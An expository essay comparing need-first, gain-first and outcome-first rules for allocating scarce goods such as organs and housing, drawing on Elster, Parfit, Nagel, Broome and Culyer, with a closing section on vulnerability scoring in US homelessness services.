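# Greatest need or greatest benefit: how scarce goods are allocated and where the two principles conflict

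## Three ways to rank people for a scarce good

Allocation by need and allocation by benefit are rival ways of deciding who gets a scarce good. They conflict most sharply when the good comes in whole units, such as a donated liver, a flat or a school place, and a society has decided that money should not determine who gets it. An institution then cannot give every claimant a little or use prices to reduce demand, so it has to rank people and work down the list until the units run out. It might put first the people who are doing worst, or those for whom the good would do most. Both approaches sound equally reasonable, but they often produce different lists.

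### Local justice

In 1992 the social theorist Jon Elster, in *Local Justice*, gave the first systematic account of how institutions make such choices in practice. The name covers a great deal. Elster (2003), in *Desempleo y justicia local*, an article mainly about layoffs, lists among its cases university admission, intensive-care beds, kidneys, adoption, conscription, public housing, and places in nurseries and old people's homes. In all of them the institution allocates the thing itself rather than money, and people cannot buy their way to it. (A conscript can no longer pay a substitute to go in his place, as he could in many countries in the nineteenth century.)

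"Local" has several senses here. Transplant teams, admissions officers and personnel managers make the decisions, though a higher body may set the supply and limit the criteria they can use. They also define efficiency narrowly. A doctor wants a kidney to survive in the patient who gets it, and does not consider whether that patient will go back to work and stop costing the state money. Finally, they do not compensate people for bad luck in other parts of life. A transplant team may take account of a patient's unusual genes, but it will not move someone up the list for having just lost a job. The "welfare" at stake is therefore usually limited, to health for the hospital and a stable home for the housing agency.

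Elster set out to catalogue how institutions allocate scarce goods. Pies and Viebranz (2007) reconstruct his long list in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit*. It includes lotteries, queues and waiting lists, status (age, sex, residence, family ties), need, efficiency, and desert, as when some armies sent decorated soldiers home first after a war. Most real institutions combine several principles, often in a points system; Elster calls mixture "the virtually exceptionless rule". Need and efficiency are still worth considering separately because they depend on how well off people are and on what the good would do for them, and a scoring system or a prediction model can at least try to estimate both.

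### Baseline level, final level and gain

In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2022), the computer scientist Sanmay Das states this part of the catalogue compactly by assuming that a single number, w, can represent a person's welfare. The *baseline level*, w0, is the person's welfare without the good, and the *final level*, w1, is their welfare after receiving it. The *gain* is the difference, w1 − w0. Each of these three numbers gives a rule for ranking people.

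- *Need-first*: give the good to the people with the lowest w0. Das's examples are the homelessness system in most of the United States, where agencies look for the most vulnerable, sometimes by means of a score, and the allocation of organs from dead donors, where the sickest patients come first.
- *Outcome-first*: give it to the people with the highest w1. Some elite public schools may work this way, choosing children who are already extremely gifted and would finish highest, even if the school itself contributes little to where they finish.
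- *Gain-first*: give it to the people with the largest w1 − w0. Here the example is triage in war, or in a hospital that has run short of ventilators. Staff pass over the patients who will recover well unaided, and also those too ill to save, and treat the people in between.

Das does not think any one of the three rankings is best for every good. He also repeats Elster's warning that a series of decisions, each fair by local standards, can still add up to a serious problem for one group.

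The baseline w0 is the level a person would reach without the good, although the phrase "before allocation" can suggest that it is their level today. The health economist Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, insists that a treatment's effect is the difference between a person's future with it and their future without it, and that a before-and-after comparison can be badly wrong. For example, a patient who scores 30 today with an infection that will clear up by itself, leaving her at 90, has a baseline of 90. Another patient scores 60 today and will fall to 10 unless treatment holds him at 60, so his gain from treatment is 50 even though his score never rises. A hospital that ranked these two by their present state would put the first patient ahead, which is the wrong order under both need-first and gain-first.

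Nobody observes w directly. Elster (2012), in *Local justice and interpersonal comparisons*, notes that institutions sometimes compare claimants' welfare itself but more often use proxies for it, and the choice of proxy can matter as much as the choice of rule. In a passage that Pies and Viebranz quote, Elster points out that doctors allocating kidneys take efficiency to mean giving the organ to the patient least likely to reject it. Counting the years patients spend off dialysis would favour the young, and keeping down the cost of treatment would favour people who can return to a paid job. All three measure how well the transplant turns out, but they favour different patients.

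In ordinary language, "give it to those who benefit most" is also ambiguous. It can mean the people who will be best off with the good (the highest w1) or the people who gain most from it (the largest w1 − w0). Roth (1993), in a review of *Local Justice*, describes the dilemma over organs as one between those in the most need and "those with the most chance of recovery", which is a final level. The two meanings are easy to confuse because they rank people in the same order when everyone has the same baseline. Patients who would all die within days without the organ come close to that case, but schoolchildren do not, since a gifted child would do well almost anywhere.

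### A worked example

Suppose that there is one unit of the good, that welfare runs from 0 to 100, and that the institution somehow knows everybody's numbers.

| Claimant | Baseline level (w0) | Final level (w1) | Gain (w1 − w0) | Rule that selects this claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 | 10 | need-first |
| Ben | 40 | 75 | 35 | gain-first |
| Cal | 85 | 92 | 7 | outcome-first |

Each rule picks a different person. Ana is worst off without the good and would still be worst off with it. Ben starts in the middle and would gain the most. Cal would end up highest, at 92 points, but would have 85 without the good and would gain less from it than either of the others. Purely as a way of helping claimants, the outcome-first rule is odd because it counts in a person's favour welfare that the good did not produce. An institution that follows it presumably has some reason to value high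 final levels in themselves.

Another candidate, Dee, is at 5 with or without the good. Dee has the lowest baseline, so the need-first rule, taken literally, gives Dee the good, and nobody is better off. Culyer has this sort of case in mind when he calls distribution by initial ill health the principle most likely to be grossly inequitable, since it can mean spending a great deal on patients who get no benefit while others go without treatment that would work.

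A defender of the worst off need not accept that result, because a long-standing way of putting the worst off first looks at how people end up. The maximin criterion chooses the allocation that leaves the worst-off person at the highest level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* describes it as putting absolute priority on the worst off, and credits John Rawls's 1971 work with getting economists to take it seriously. With Dee in the group, maximin produces a tie, because the lowest level is 5 whoever gets the good. *Leximin* refines maximin by comparing the second worst-off when there is a tie, then the third, and so on. Here the second-lowest level is 20 if Ana gets the good and 10 if anyone else does, so leximin selects Ana.

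Leximin and the outcome-first rule both use final levels, but they give very different results because the outcome-first rule counts only the recipient's final level, while leximin counts everyone's, including the levels of those who receive nothing.

For a single kind of good that harms nobody, leximin is equivalent to need-first once people who would gain nothing are excluded. If two claimants would both gain, giving the good to the worse off raises the lower of their two levels, while giving it to the other leaves that level unchanged. Under leximin, the good therefore always goes to the worse off, however small the gain. If it would raise Dee from 5 to 6, it would go to her instead of Ana, even though Ben would gain 35 points. In *Needs-Based Justice*, the political philosopher David Miller makes the corresponding complaint about strict priority for the neediest, which is that it responds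 to how deep a person's need is but ignores how far the resources would reduce it. He suggests that the difficulty arises because a distribution according to need responds to the needs people start with but also leaves a pattern of unmet needs, and it is "by no means clear" which of these should matter for justice.

### When the rules agree

A person's final level is their baseline level plus their gain, so how much the rules conflict depends on how gains vary with baseline levels.

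If the good adds the same amount to everyone, need-first and outcome-first rank people in opposite orders. Suppose it would raise Ana from 10 points to 20, Ben from 40 to 50 and Cal from 85 to 95. Need-first starts with the lowest initial score and ranks them Ana, Ben, Cal. Outcome-first starts with the highest final score, and because equal gains don't change who is ahead, it ranks them Cal, Ben, Ana. Gain-first can't rank them because they all gain 10 points.

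If instead the gains are larger the worse off people are, need-first and gain-first give the same ranking. If the good adds 30 points to Ana, 20 to Ben and 5 to Cal, both rules rank Ana first, Ben second and Cal third. Outcome-first still ranks Cal first, because he finishes at 90 and Ana at 40. It would rank Ana first only if the good raised her above the levels Ben and Cal would reach with it. A complete cure that brings every patient to 100 is the borderline case. Each patient's gain is then 100 minus their baseline level, so the sickest gain most, but outcome-first ranks all patients equally.

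In the opposite pattern, people who are already better off gain more, so gain-first and outcome-first both favor them, while need-first favors the worse off. Advanced teaching that only well-prepared pupils can follow might be an example. Elster asks whether schools should give extra resources to their least gifted or their most gifted children, which is hard to answer partly because it is unclear who would gain more.

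In the original example, the gain is small for Ana, who is worst off, large for Ben, and small again for Cal, who is best off. Battlefield triage follows the same pattern. The two rules agree when the choice is between people like Ben and Cal, because the worse off gain more, but they disagree among the most desperate claimants, where the worse off gain less. Pies and Viebranz quote Elster's view that need and efficiency often favour the same people, because those who need a good most can also make better use of it, but that in some cases the worst off "may be too badly off to derive much benefit". Which of these patterns a given housing programme or transplant list follows is an empirical question that arguments about principles can't settle.

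### Gain and the total

Unlike the others, the gain-first rule makes the sum of everyone's welfare as large as possible when there is one kind of good. A utilitarian would want this because utilitarians judge an allocation by that sum.

The reason is short. Without the good, the total is the sum of all the baseline levels. Each unit then adds the gain of the person who receives it:

total welfare = (sum of everyone's w0) + (sum of the recipients' gains)

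The first bracket is the same whoever is served, so the only way to raise the total is to raise the second, and with k units to hand out the way to do that is to serve the k people with the largest gains. In the example the four baseline levels add up to 140. The total becomes 175 if Ben gets the good, 150 if Ana does, 147 with Cal and 140 with Dee. Some assumptions are at work here. The units have to be identical, each person can use only one, and serving one claimant must not change how the others fare. (A vaccine that also protects the neighbours would break the last of these.)

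When a good can be divided, ranking people by benefit needs only a small change. Carter, Gordon and Watt (2016) show in *Competing principles for allocating health care resources* that the total benefit is greatest when each unit goes to whoever would gain most from it. A person's gain from each extra unit usually shrinks as they receive more, so one allocates units this way until the next one would do as much good for one person as for any other.

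When there are several kinds of good, ranking people by gain may not produce the largest total gain. Elster distinguishes tasks of selection, in which an institution ranks people and serves them from the top down, from tasks of placement, in which it matches people to units that differ from one another. Roth gives this distinction some prominence in his review. Suppose an agency has one permanent flat and one short course of help with the rent. Eli would gain 30 points from the flat and 28 from the rent help, while Fay would gain 25 from the flat and only 5 from the rent help. Eli's 30 is the largest single gain, so an agency that ranks by gain gives him the flat and Fay the rent help, for a total of 35 points. The reverse assignment would produce 53. Taking the largest gain first ignores the fact that Eli does nearly as well either way and Fay does not, so the agency has to compare the totals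 for whole assignments.

This is presumably why Das calls triage "greedy" and distinguishes it from the efficient allocation. He adds that serving people by highest final level is also no substitute for the utilitarian assignment when there are multiple interventions. That is true, but the outcome-first rule can fall short even with one good and no matching to do, since choosing Cal leaves the total 28 points lower than choosing Ben would.

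### Two meanings of need

So far, "need" has meant a low baseline level. Many health economists use the word differently, and in their sense Dee, the worst-off person in the example, does not need the good at all.

Culyer argues that people need things for a purpose. The purpose of health care is health, so a person can need it only if it would make their health better than it would be without the care. In this sense, an ill person who cannot benefit from care does not need it. Culyer contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Norman Daniels, who weighs a need by how far illness has narrowed the range of life plans normally open to a person. On Daniels's account, someone can need care that will not widen that range again.

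People can be ranked by how badly off they are or by how much help could do for them. Culyer and Wagstaff (1992), in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care*, treat initial health and capacity to benefit as separate grounds for allocation, and need as a third. Need is separate because Culyer defines its *amount* as the resources it would take to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit, so someone whom treatment helps slowly and expensively can have a large need and a modest possible gain.

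An example from Carter and colleagues shows most clearly how much depends on the definition. They divide six identical treatments between two patients, A and B, who both start at a health level of zero. Treatment works far better on A, whose health could rise by at most 65 units, which would take five treatments. B's could rise by at most about 24 units, which they suppose would take twelve.

| What the division follows | Treatments for A | Treatments for B |
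|---|---|---|
| Need as poor initial health | 3 | 3 |
| Need as resources required to exhaust capacity to benefit | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Largest total health | between 3 and 4 | between 2 and 3 |
| Equal final health | about 0.7 | about 5.3 |

The first two rows both fit the slogan "to each according to need". Some writers define need as capacity to benefit per treatment, and under that definition the third row could fit it too. The last row is the only one that leaves the two patients equally healthy, but it leaves both at 22, far below what A could have reached.

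Culyer and Wagstaff, in *Need, equality and social justice*, deny that distributing by need is linked at all to making people more equal, though the link is commonly assumed. Culyer gives the example of two patients, Charlie and Dawn, who are equally ill and would each require the same spending to get all the benefit medicine can give them. Their needs are equal, so they get equal shares of a budget too small for both. But Dawn responds well to treatment and Charlie only modestly, so they end up with unequal health. Culyer (2015), in *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, concludes that allocation according to need typically has this effect. He would aim to narrow differences in health itself rather than distribute care in proportion to need on either definition.

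The ambiguity can make a disagreement about words look like one about facts. A caseworker might put Dee at the top of the list as the neediest claimant, while a doctor turns her away because she does not need the treatment. The two may still agree on both of her numbers.

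## The case for serving those in greatest need

A caseworker and a doctor who agree on how badly off each person is and how much each would gain can still disagree about whom to help, because being badly off and standing to gain a lot are both reasons to give someone a scarce good. Anyone who defends serving the neediest first has to explain why being worse off should take priority over gaining more. Philosophers have offered several different explanations, but most of them support a weaker principle than that.

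### Priority for the worse off

In his 1977 lecture *The Justification of Equality*, Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to an expensive city, where the second child could get special treatment but the first would live in a dangerous neighbourhood, or to a leafy suburb where the first would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the first child would benefit substantially more from the suburb than the second would from the city, where treatment would make the second child "only less miserable". He still thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, though this urgency can be outweighed.

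In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Derek Parfit developed this case into a general theory that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He called it the Priority View, and most philosophers now call it *prioritarianism*. Utilitarians also tend to help the badly off first, but only because they are often easier to help. A prioritarian would favour the badly off even when they are harder to help.

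The view also does not depend on a belief in equality. Parfit compares being badly off to being at a high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, in the example of Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, Ana's 10 points give a hospital the same reason to help her whether or not Cal exists. Prioritarians therefore don't have to accept, as people who think inequality is bad in itself do, that blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement even though it would do nothing for the blind.

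The view is easy to write down. Let v(w) be the moral value of someone's being at welfare level w. It always rises with w, but each further point adds less than the one before. Giving someone the good is then worth

v(w1) − v(w0)

and the same gain is worth more when it starts from a lower baseline. Arneson (2014) ties the extra moral value to how badly off the person would be without the benefit, which is the baseline level again. For a concrete curve, Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, uses the square root, purely as an illustration. Applied to the four claimants, it gives these values:

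| Claimant | Baseline to final level | Gain | Weighted gain (√w1 − √w0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 to 20 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Ben | 40 to 75 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cal | 85 to 92 | 7 | 0.4 |
| Dee | 5 to 5 | 0 | 0 |

Each of Ana's points counts for about twice as much as each of Ben's, but Ben gains three and a half times as many, so the good goes to him. A steeper curve can reverse this. With the natural logarithm in place of the square root, Ana scores 0.69 and Ben 0.63, so the good goes to her. Parfit doesn't say which curve is right. He thinks large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and that how large is a matter of judgement.

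No continuous curve of this kind, however steep, matches need-first in every case. Ben's 35-point gain has a fixed positive value, while the value of a gain to someone worse off approaches zero as the gain shrinks. A small enough gain to that person is therefore worth less than Ben's. So prioritarianism supports giving the worse off extra weight but rules out giving them absolute priority.

### The strongest complaint

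Another argument for helping the worst off is based on the objections each person could raise to a decision. Nagel suggests comparing people in pairs and looking for the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. He thinks helping the handicapped child would be just as urgent if the family had a second healthy child, because the healthy children's disappointments cannot be added together to outweigh their sibling's claim.

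T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism* has a similar structure. It holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. One interpretation, the Complaint Model, applies this test by measuring how strongly each person could object to each option. Voorhoeve explains the motive for the model with the example of a local council that can afford one of two projects. It can remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea, which would raise her from 49 to 79 points, or improve the park where Bob walks his dog, which would raise him from 48 to 52. Under a need-first rule, the council would improve the park because Bob is one point worse off than Ann, although she would gain 30 points and he would gain 4.

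In Voorhoeve's version, a person's complaint against an option is the moral value they lose by not getting the option that is best for them. With the square-root curve, Ann's complaint against improving the park is 1.9 and Bob's against removing the wall is 0.3, so the council should remove the wall. If Bob were instead very badly off, at 0 without the park and 4 with it, he would still gain 4 points, but his complaint would be 2.0 and the council should improve the park. His gain would be less than a seventh the size of Ann's, and it would take priority only because he is so much worse off than she is.

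The complaint of someone who fails to get the good is v(w1) − v(w0), the same as the prioritarian's weighted gain. If there is only one unit to hand out and each claimant can benefit only by receiving it, ranking people by complaint therefore gives the same order as prioritarianism, given the same curve. Under the square root, Ben has the strongest complaint of the four. Someone who misses out on a good loses the gain, adjusted for their level, so the person with the most to lose is not always the neediest, although people sometimes defend need-first by appealing to whoever has the most to lose.

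The two approaches lead to different choices when one option affects many people, because the Complaint Model compares individual complaints without adding them up. Voorhoeve imagines 900 people with the same progressive disease, living a day's drive apart along an island's one-way coast road. A doctor who takes the first route treats them in order, so the first patient waits one day and the last waits 900. The second route starts with the patient who would have been last. That patient waits only two days, but everyone else waits two days longer than on the first route, and the longest wait is 901 days.

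Under the Complaint Model, the doctor must take the second route, because one person's complaint of 898 days is far larger than anyone else's complaint of two. Yet this makes every place in the queue a day worse, including the worst one, which is a strange result for a theory meant to protect people at the bottom. Voorhoeve shows that adding up the complaints would avoid this result, but adding them up is equivalent to prioritarianism.

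Nagel himself has doubts about ignoring numbers. He finds it very hard to believe that sparing a few very poor people severe hardship must come before sparing slightly better-off people a less severe but still substantial hardship, no matter how many people are in the second group.

### Claims in proportion to need

The philosopher John Broome separates fairness from doing good. He calls a reason for giving someone a good a *claim* when that reason is a duty owed to the person. A doctor might have a reason to treat a surgeon first because the surgeon will go on to save others, but that reason is not a duty owed to the surgeon. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. In *Good, Fairness and QALYs*, Broome (1988) calls need one of the most plausible sources of claims.

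Proportional fairness gives more to people with stronger claims, but it doesn't support need-first. Suppose Ana's need gives her a claim to home nursing twice as strong as Ben's, and there are twelve hours a week to share out. Proportional fairness gives her eight hours and him four. An agency that follows need-first gives her all twelve, at least until she has caught up with him. Broome explicitly rejects the idea that stronger claims may justly override weaker ones. On his view, an agency that works down a list in order of need treats everybody below the cut-off unfairly, because their weaker claims get nothing.

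Broome considers a case in which people have equal claims to a good but hold unequal amounts of it, and a little more becomes available. Giving it to the person with the least would make the final shares fairest, but Broome finds it incredible that nobody else has any claim to it. If it went to the person who already had the most, that would surely be unfair to the person with the second least as well as to the person with the least.

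Patients cannot take turns using a donated liver. For goods like this, Broome's account suggests a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims, in which the neediest patient has the best chance but no guarantee.

Fairness alone also can't justify giving a scarce good to anyone. Broome, in a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, holds that fairness is perfectly achieved when all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get "none at all". On this view, a hospital that threw a liver away would be perfectly fair to patients with equal claims. The reason not to throw it away is that it would do somebody good, and once that reason counts, it can be weighed against fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway. Broome (1994), in *Fairness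 versus doing the most good*, finds a similar conflict in rationing medical care.

### Rescue and abandonment

People will spend huge sums to rescue a trapped miner but hesitate to fund safety measures that would save more miners, whom nobody can identify. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen called this impulse the *rule of rescue* in 1986. It seems to favour the sickest patient on a waiting list, because that patient's danger is the most visible.

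The case for rescuing a known victim gives less guidance on transplants than in a mine accident, because everyone on a transplant list is known. The sickest patient differs from the others in being closest to death. If one patient will die next week without a liver and another will die next year, there is a good practical reason to treat the first one now, because a second liver may turn up in time to save the other. But that reason depends on saving more people. If there will never be a second liver, it no longer applies, and anyone who still wants to treat the sickest patient first needs a different reason.

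Das reports the argument that passing over the sickest patients would make people feel they could be abandoned, which would harm well-being and social cohesion, even if transplanting less sick patients earlier in their wait might produce better results overall.

That is a serious consideration, and it is about gains, because if millions of healthy people would live with the fear of being written off, their loss belongs in the total alongside the patients' gains. The size of that loss is an empirical question, and Das does not measure it. The effect could also run the other way if the public learned that many organs went to patients who died soon afterwards. Das observes that societies accept triage in short emergencies such as a pandemic, despite the problem of abandonment, so the fear presumably depends a good deal on the setting. It may also depend on what happens to the patients who are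 passed over, since sending them home with nothing abandons them in a way that offering good palliative care does not.

### Past disadvantage and whole lives

Many people feel that someone who has had a hard life is owed something for it. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, credits the philosopher Larry Temkin with the underlying idea that it is in some way bad for people to end up worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. Parfit describes a version in which these people have a special claim to be raised to the others' level, but no claim to have the others brought down.

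The argument does not justify need-first, though, because compensation and need-first can favour different people. Suppose two people would both be at 30 without a flat. One grew up in care and has been poor ever since, while the other lost a good salary last year. Their baselines are equal, so need-first treats them alike, but compensation favours the first. To compensate people, an agency would have to look into their pasts and into who was to blame for what. Adler's own principle applies only to people who have behaved equally prudently. Few housing offices would want to make these judgements. Elster observed that institutions of this kind mostly do not try to make up for bad luck elsewhere in a person's life.

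Taking the past into account raises a larger problem, because "worst off" can describe someone's condition now or their life as a whole. A 75-year-old who will die within weeks without treatment is worse off now than a less sick 25-year-old who, without it, will live in poor health until 45. But over a whole life, the worse off by far is the younger patient, who would die thirty years younger, after twenty years of poor health.

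Nagel, like Rawls, compares whole lives. A good decade can make up for a bad one in the same person's life, but not in someone else's. On that basis the 25-year-old should come first. Yet Nagel also writes of satisfying the most urgent needs first, and Parfit points out that Nagel conflates two different principles. To separate them, Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and subsidising sports grounds or seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment would bring only slight relief, and everyone involved would prefer the holiday. Funding the treatment would therefore give a smaller benefit to people whose lives are better. Parfit does not find this choice absurd, but he denies that it is egalitarian in any way.

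Hospitals that put the sickest patients first are relying on something like urgency. Nagel and Rawls argue for favouring the worse off, meaning people whose lives are going badly as a whole, and their arguments may support treating a different patient first.

### The bottomless pit

Suppose that an agency has twenty hours of nursing to allocate and that, this time, Dee can benefit a little. She starts at 5 and would gain a fifth of a point from each hour, while Ana starts at 10 and would gain four points. An agency that always serves whoever is currently worst off gives Dee all twenty hours. She ends at 9, still the lowest of the group, and Ana stays at 10 when she could have reached 90. If the budget were larger and a patient's condition kept slipping back, that patient could go on receiving every hour indefinitely. Critics use the unkind term *bottomless pit* for such a patient, but the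 difficulty they describe is real.

Excluding people who would gain nothing doesn't help here, because Dee would gain something. The agency could require a minimum gain per hour, as many would in practice, but it would then be ranking partly by gain, and a patient just short of the minimum would get nothing however desperate she was. Or it could treat people within a few points of one another as equally needy and choose between them by gain. That works for Ann and Bob, whose one-point difference is probably smaller than the measurement error, but Dee, at 5, would still be served before Ben, at 40, even though she would gain very little and he would gain a lot.

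Nagel gives up absolute priority at this point. He calls the simplest rule, that any improvement for someone worse off outweighs any improvement for someone better off, "not especially plausible". He thinks it more reasonable to treat a large improvement for someone somewhat better off as more urgent than a very small one for someone worse off. On the square-root curve, Dee's first hour of nursing is worth about 0.04 and Ana's about 0.58, so Ana gets the nursing.

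But weighting does not always remove the problem. With a logarithmic curve, raising someone from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising someone else from 50 to 100, because both are doublings. If the curve is steep enough near the bottom of the scale, tiny gains to the worst off can again outweigh large gains to others.

### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt doubted that being worse off than others matters at all. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more. This is the *sufficiency* view. In one of his examples, ten people each need at least five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If each person got four, everyone would die, but giving five each to eight people would save those eight. In such cases, Frankfurt thought it better to bring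 as many people as possible up to the threshold.

In the example, who should get the good on this view depends on the threshold for having enough. If the threshold is 60, Ben should get it, because he is the only one it would lift over the threshold. If it is 15, Ana should get it, because Ben and Cal already have enough. If it is 30, nobody would cross the threshold whoever got the good, so counting the people who have enough doesn't settle who should get it.

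With the threshold at 60, the head-count would put someone who would go from 59 to 61 ahead of someone who would go from 10 to 55, which is hard to defend. A milder version would drop the head-count and give extra weight to anyone below the threshold. Parfit notes that some writers apply priority this way, dividing people into the badly off and the well off. This version explains quite well why Cal's extra seven points seem to matter so little. But it gives no way to choose among several people who all lack enough, as nearly everyone in a housing queue or an intensive-care unit does.

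### When ranking by baseline is right

Some philosophers have hoped to derive a stronger conclusion from impartiality alone. Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they would be or how likely they were to be anyone in particular. He argued that they would protect whoever was worst off. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi replied that no sensible person chooses by considering only the worst possible outcome. Someone who did, and who had to choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a wonderful one in Chicago, would have to stay in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash.

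Harsanyi thought that the chooser should assume an equal chance of being each person. Adler points out that a risk-neutral chooser who did so would not even prefer an equal distribution to an unequal one with the same total. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004), in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*, model such choices formally and find that they often favour the better off in the division of wealth. They derive priority for the worse off by adding a separate principle of solidarity, and acknowledge that the derivation has to assume something very close to priority. Nagel had similarly objected that Rawls's conditions behind the veil ensure that urgency counts and numbers do not, "but that is the issue".

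Adler's own argument is more modest, and I think most readers would find it harder to resist. He defends the *Pigou–Dalton principle*, which economists use in measuring inequality. It holds that moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that nothing is lost in the transfer, the two do not swap ranks and nobody else is affected. Suppose the good would add 10 points of welfare to either Ana, who is at 10, or Ben, who is at 40. Ana and Ben end up at 10 and 50 if Ben gets it, and at 20 and 40 if Ana does. The second outcome is the first with 10 points moved from Ben to Ana, so the principle favors it. Only Ana and Ben are affected, and each would gain the same amount. If they have also been equally prudent, their claims differ only in that Ana is worse off, and it would be perverse to count that against her.

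Ranking by baseline is therefore correct when gains are equal. It is also a reasonable policy for an agency that knows how badly off its applicants are but not which of them it would help most. Adler does not extend the argument to unequal gains, and he allows that a better-off person with sufficiently more to gain might plausibly argue that fairness favors them. If an agency learns that Ben would gain 35 points and Ana 10, it has to decide how much more each of Ana's points is worth. It may well put her first, but it cannot make that decision from the baselines alone.

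## Homelessness services: ranking by vulnerability

Homelessness agencies in the United States usually know far more about how badly off their applicants are than about how much housing would help each of them. Most have ranked applicants by *vulnerability*, which means roughly how likely a person is to come to harm if nobody houses them. This applies the need-first rule on a national scale and under severe scarcity. Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 units of permanent housing for them, most already occupied (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*).

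### From interview to match

Housing providers in Los Angeles used to run their own eligibility checks and fill vacancies first come, first served. This often left the most vulnerable people on long waiting lists, according to *Coordinated Entry System*, an account by Home For Good, which helped to replace the arrangement. Since 2012 the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the communities it funds to assess applicants in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. About 400 regional bodies, known as Continuums of Care, run this system, which is called *coordinated entry*.

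Suppose an outreach worker in Los Angeles surveys a woman who is living in her car. The survey, the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), has 35 questions and gives her a score from 0 to 17. The worker enters the score in a shared database along with her age, location and other details. For years a score of 8 or more put a person in the queue for *permanent supportive housing*, a subsidised home with no time limit and a caseworker's help, and the highest scorers came first. People with lower scores might get something less intensive, such as *rapid rehousing*, which is temporary help with the rent.

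When a unit came free, a "matcher" in her part of the county looked for somebody near the top of the list who could take it. This was often not the person with the highest score, because funders reserve some units for particular groups, such as veterans or people with HIV. Since July 2024 the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) has matched people to permanent supportive housing centrally. A match is still only a recommendation. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* that the landlord also has to accept the tenant.

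Supply has a lot to do with where a cut-off such as 8 falls, although the number can look like a finding about who needs supportive housing. The Coalition on Homelessness' *A New Coordinated Entry* (2022) observes that the number of available units and subsidies dictates how many people San Francisco counts as the worst off.

### What the score measures

The VI-SPDAT asks about a person's housing history, risks, social life and daily functioning, and health. A need-first rule depends on how the person would fare in future without the housing, so the total score is a guess at that future from facts about the past and present. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that neither the points nor the cut-offs came from data on what happened to people under different kinds of help.

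A 2018 evaluation by Brown and colleagues questioned whether the VI-SPDAT survey was reliable and whether it validly predicted who would return to homelessness. The most detailed evidence comes from Los Angeles, in the USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). With a community advisory board, most of whose members had been homeless, the researchers defined vulnerability as the risk of jail, hospitalisation, psychiatric holds and death, all of which appear in county records. They found that the VI-SPDAT was not much better than a random guess at predicting these events.

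The tool was also racially biased. Black and Latino clients generally scored lower than white clients, even when they were more likely to come to harm later. The tool therefore failed by the need-first rule's own standard, because it put people at lower risk ahead of people at higher risk. Of 45 providers the researchers surveyed in 2020, 13% thought the tool worked very well for white clients and 6% thought it did for Black clients.

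Some of the trouble comes from asking people to describe themselves. More than two-thirds of the providers said the sensitivity of the questions was a serious problem, and about half said the same of clients' lack of trust. Someone who has just met the interviewer may well not mention drug use or a stay in a psychiatric ward and will look less vulnerable as a result, even though the people with the most to hide could easily be among those most at risk.

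### Newer tools and changing federal policy

OrgCode, the consultancy behind the VI-SPDAT, told communities in December 2020 to phase it out, but Santa Clara County in California and parts of Canada were still using it in 2024.

In Los Angeles, the USC team reweighted the survey's items, kept 19 of them and had the advisory board reword most of those. The researchers report that a measure of accuracy rose by 11%, while racial bias fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients. The reduction in bias is impressive, but the gain in accuracy is modest for a tool that started close to chance. By April 2026 the county was training staff on a 19-item successor for adults, which Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) describes as a way to assess vulnerability and help connect people to "the right type of housing". The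 USC team had stressed that its tool could be used to rank people but not to determine which kind of housing would suit them. They wrote that some people with high scores may manage with short-term help and some with low scores may need supportive housing.

Other places have gone in different directions:

- King County, which includes Seattle, dropped the VI-SPDAT in March 2022 for a triage tool with two questions, according to KCRHA's *Assessment*, a page by the regional homelessness authority. By late 2025 it was ranking people by how long they had been homeless and wanted to stop. KCRHA's *Assessment Pilot Workgroup Updates* (2025) sets out a plan to test a fuller triage tool followed by a short vulnerability assessment.
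- Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a model that does without the interview. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *The Allegheny Homelessness Tool* lists 964 predictors drawn from records such as jail, court, child-welfare and behavioural-health files. The model combines predictions of four events, including a jail booking and four or more emergency-room visits.
- Austin was still redesigning its system in June 2026, and Austin ECHO's *Review of Best Practices to Inform Austin/Travis County CE Redesign* (2026) gathers what other cities told its researchers.

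Time spent homeless is easier to check than a psychiatric history, but ranking people by it means they get help only after prolonged harm. Administrative records don't depend on what a client is willing to tell a stranger, but someone who has avoided hospitals and the police will have few records, however serious their condition.

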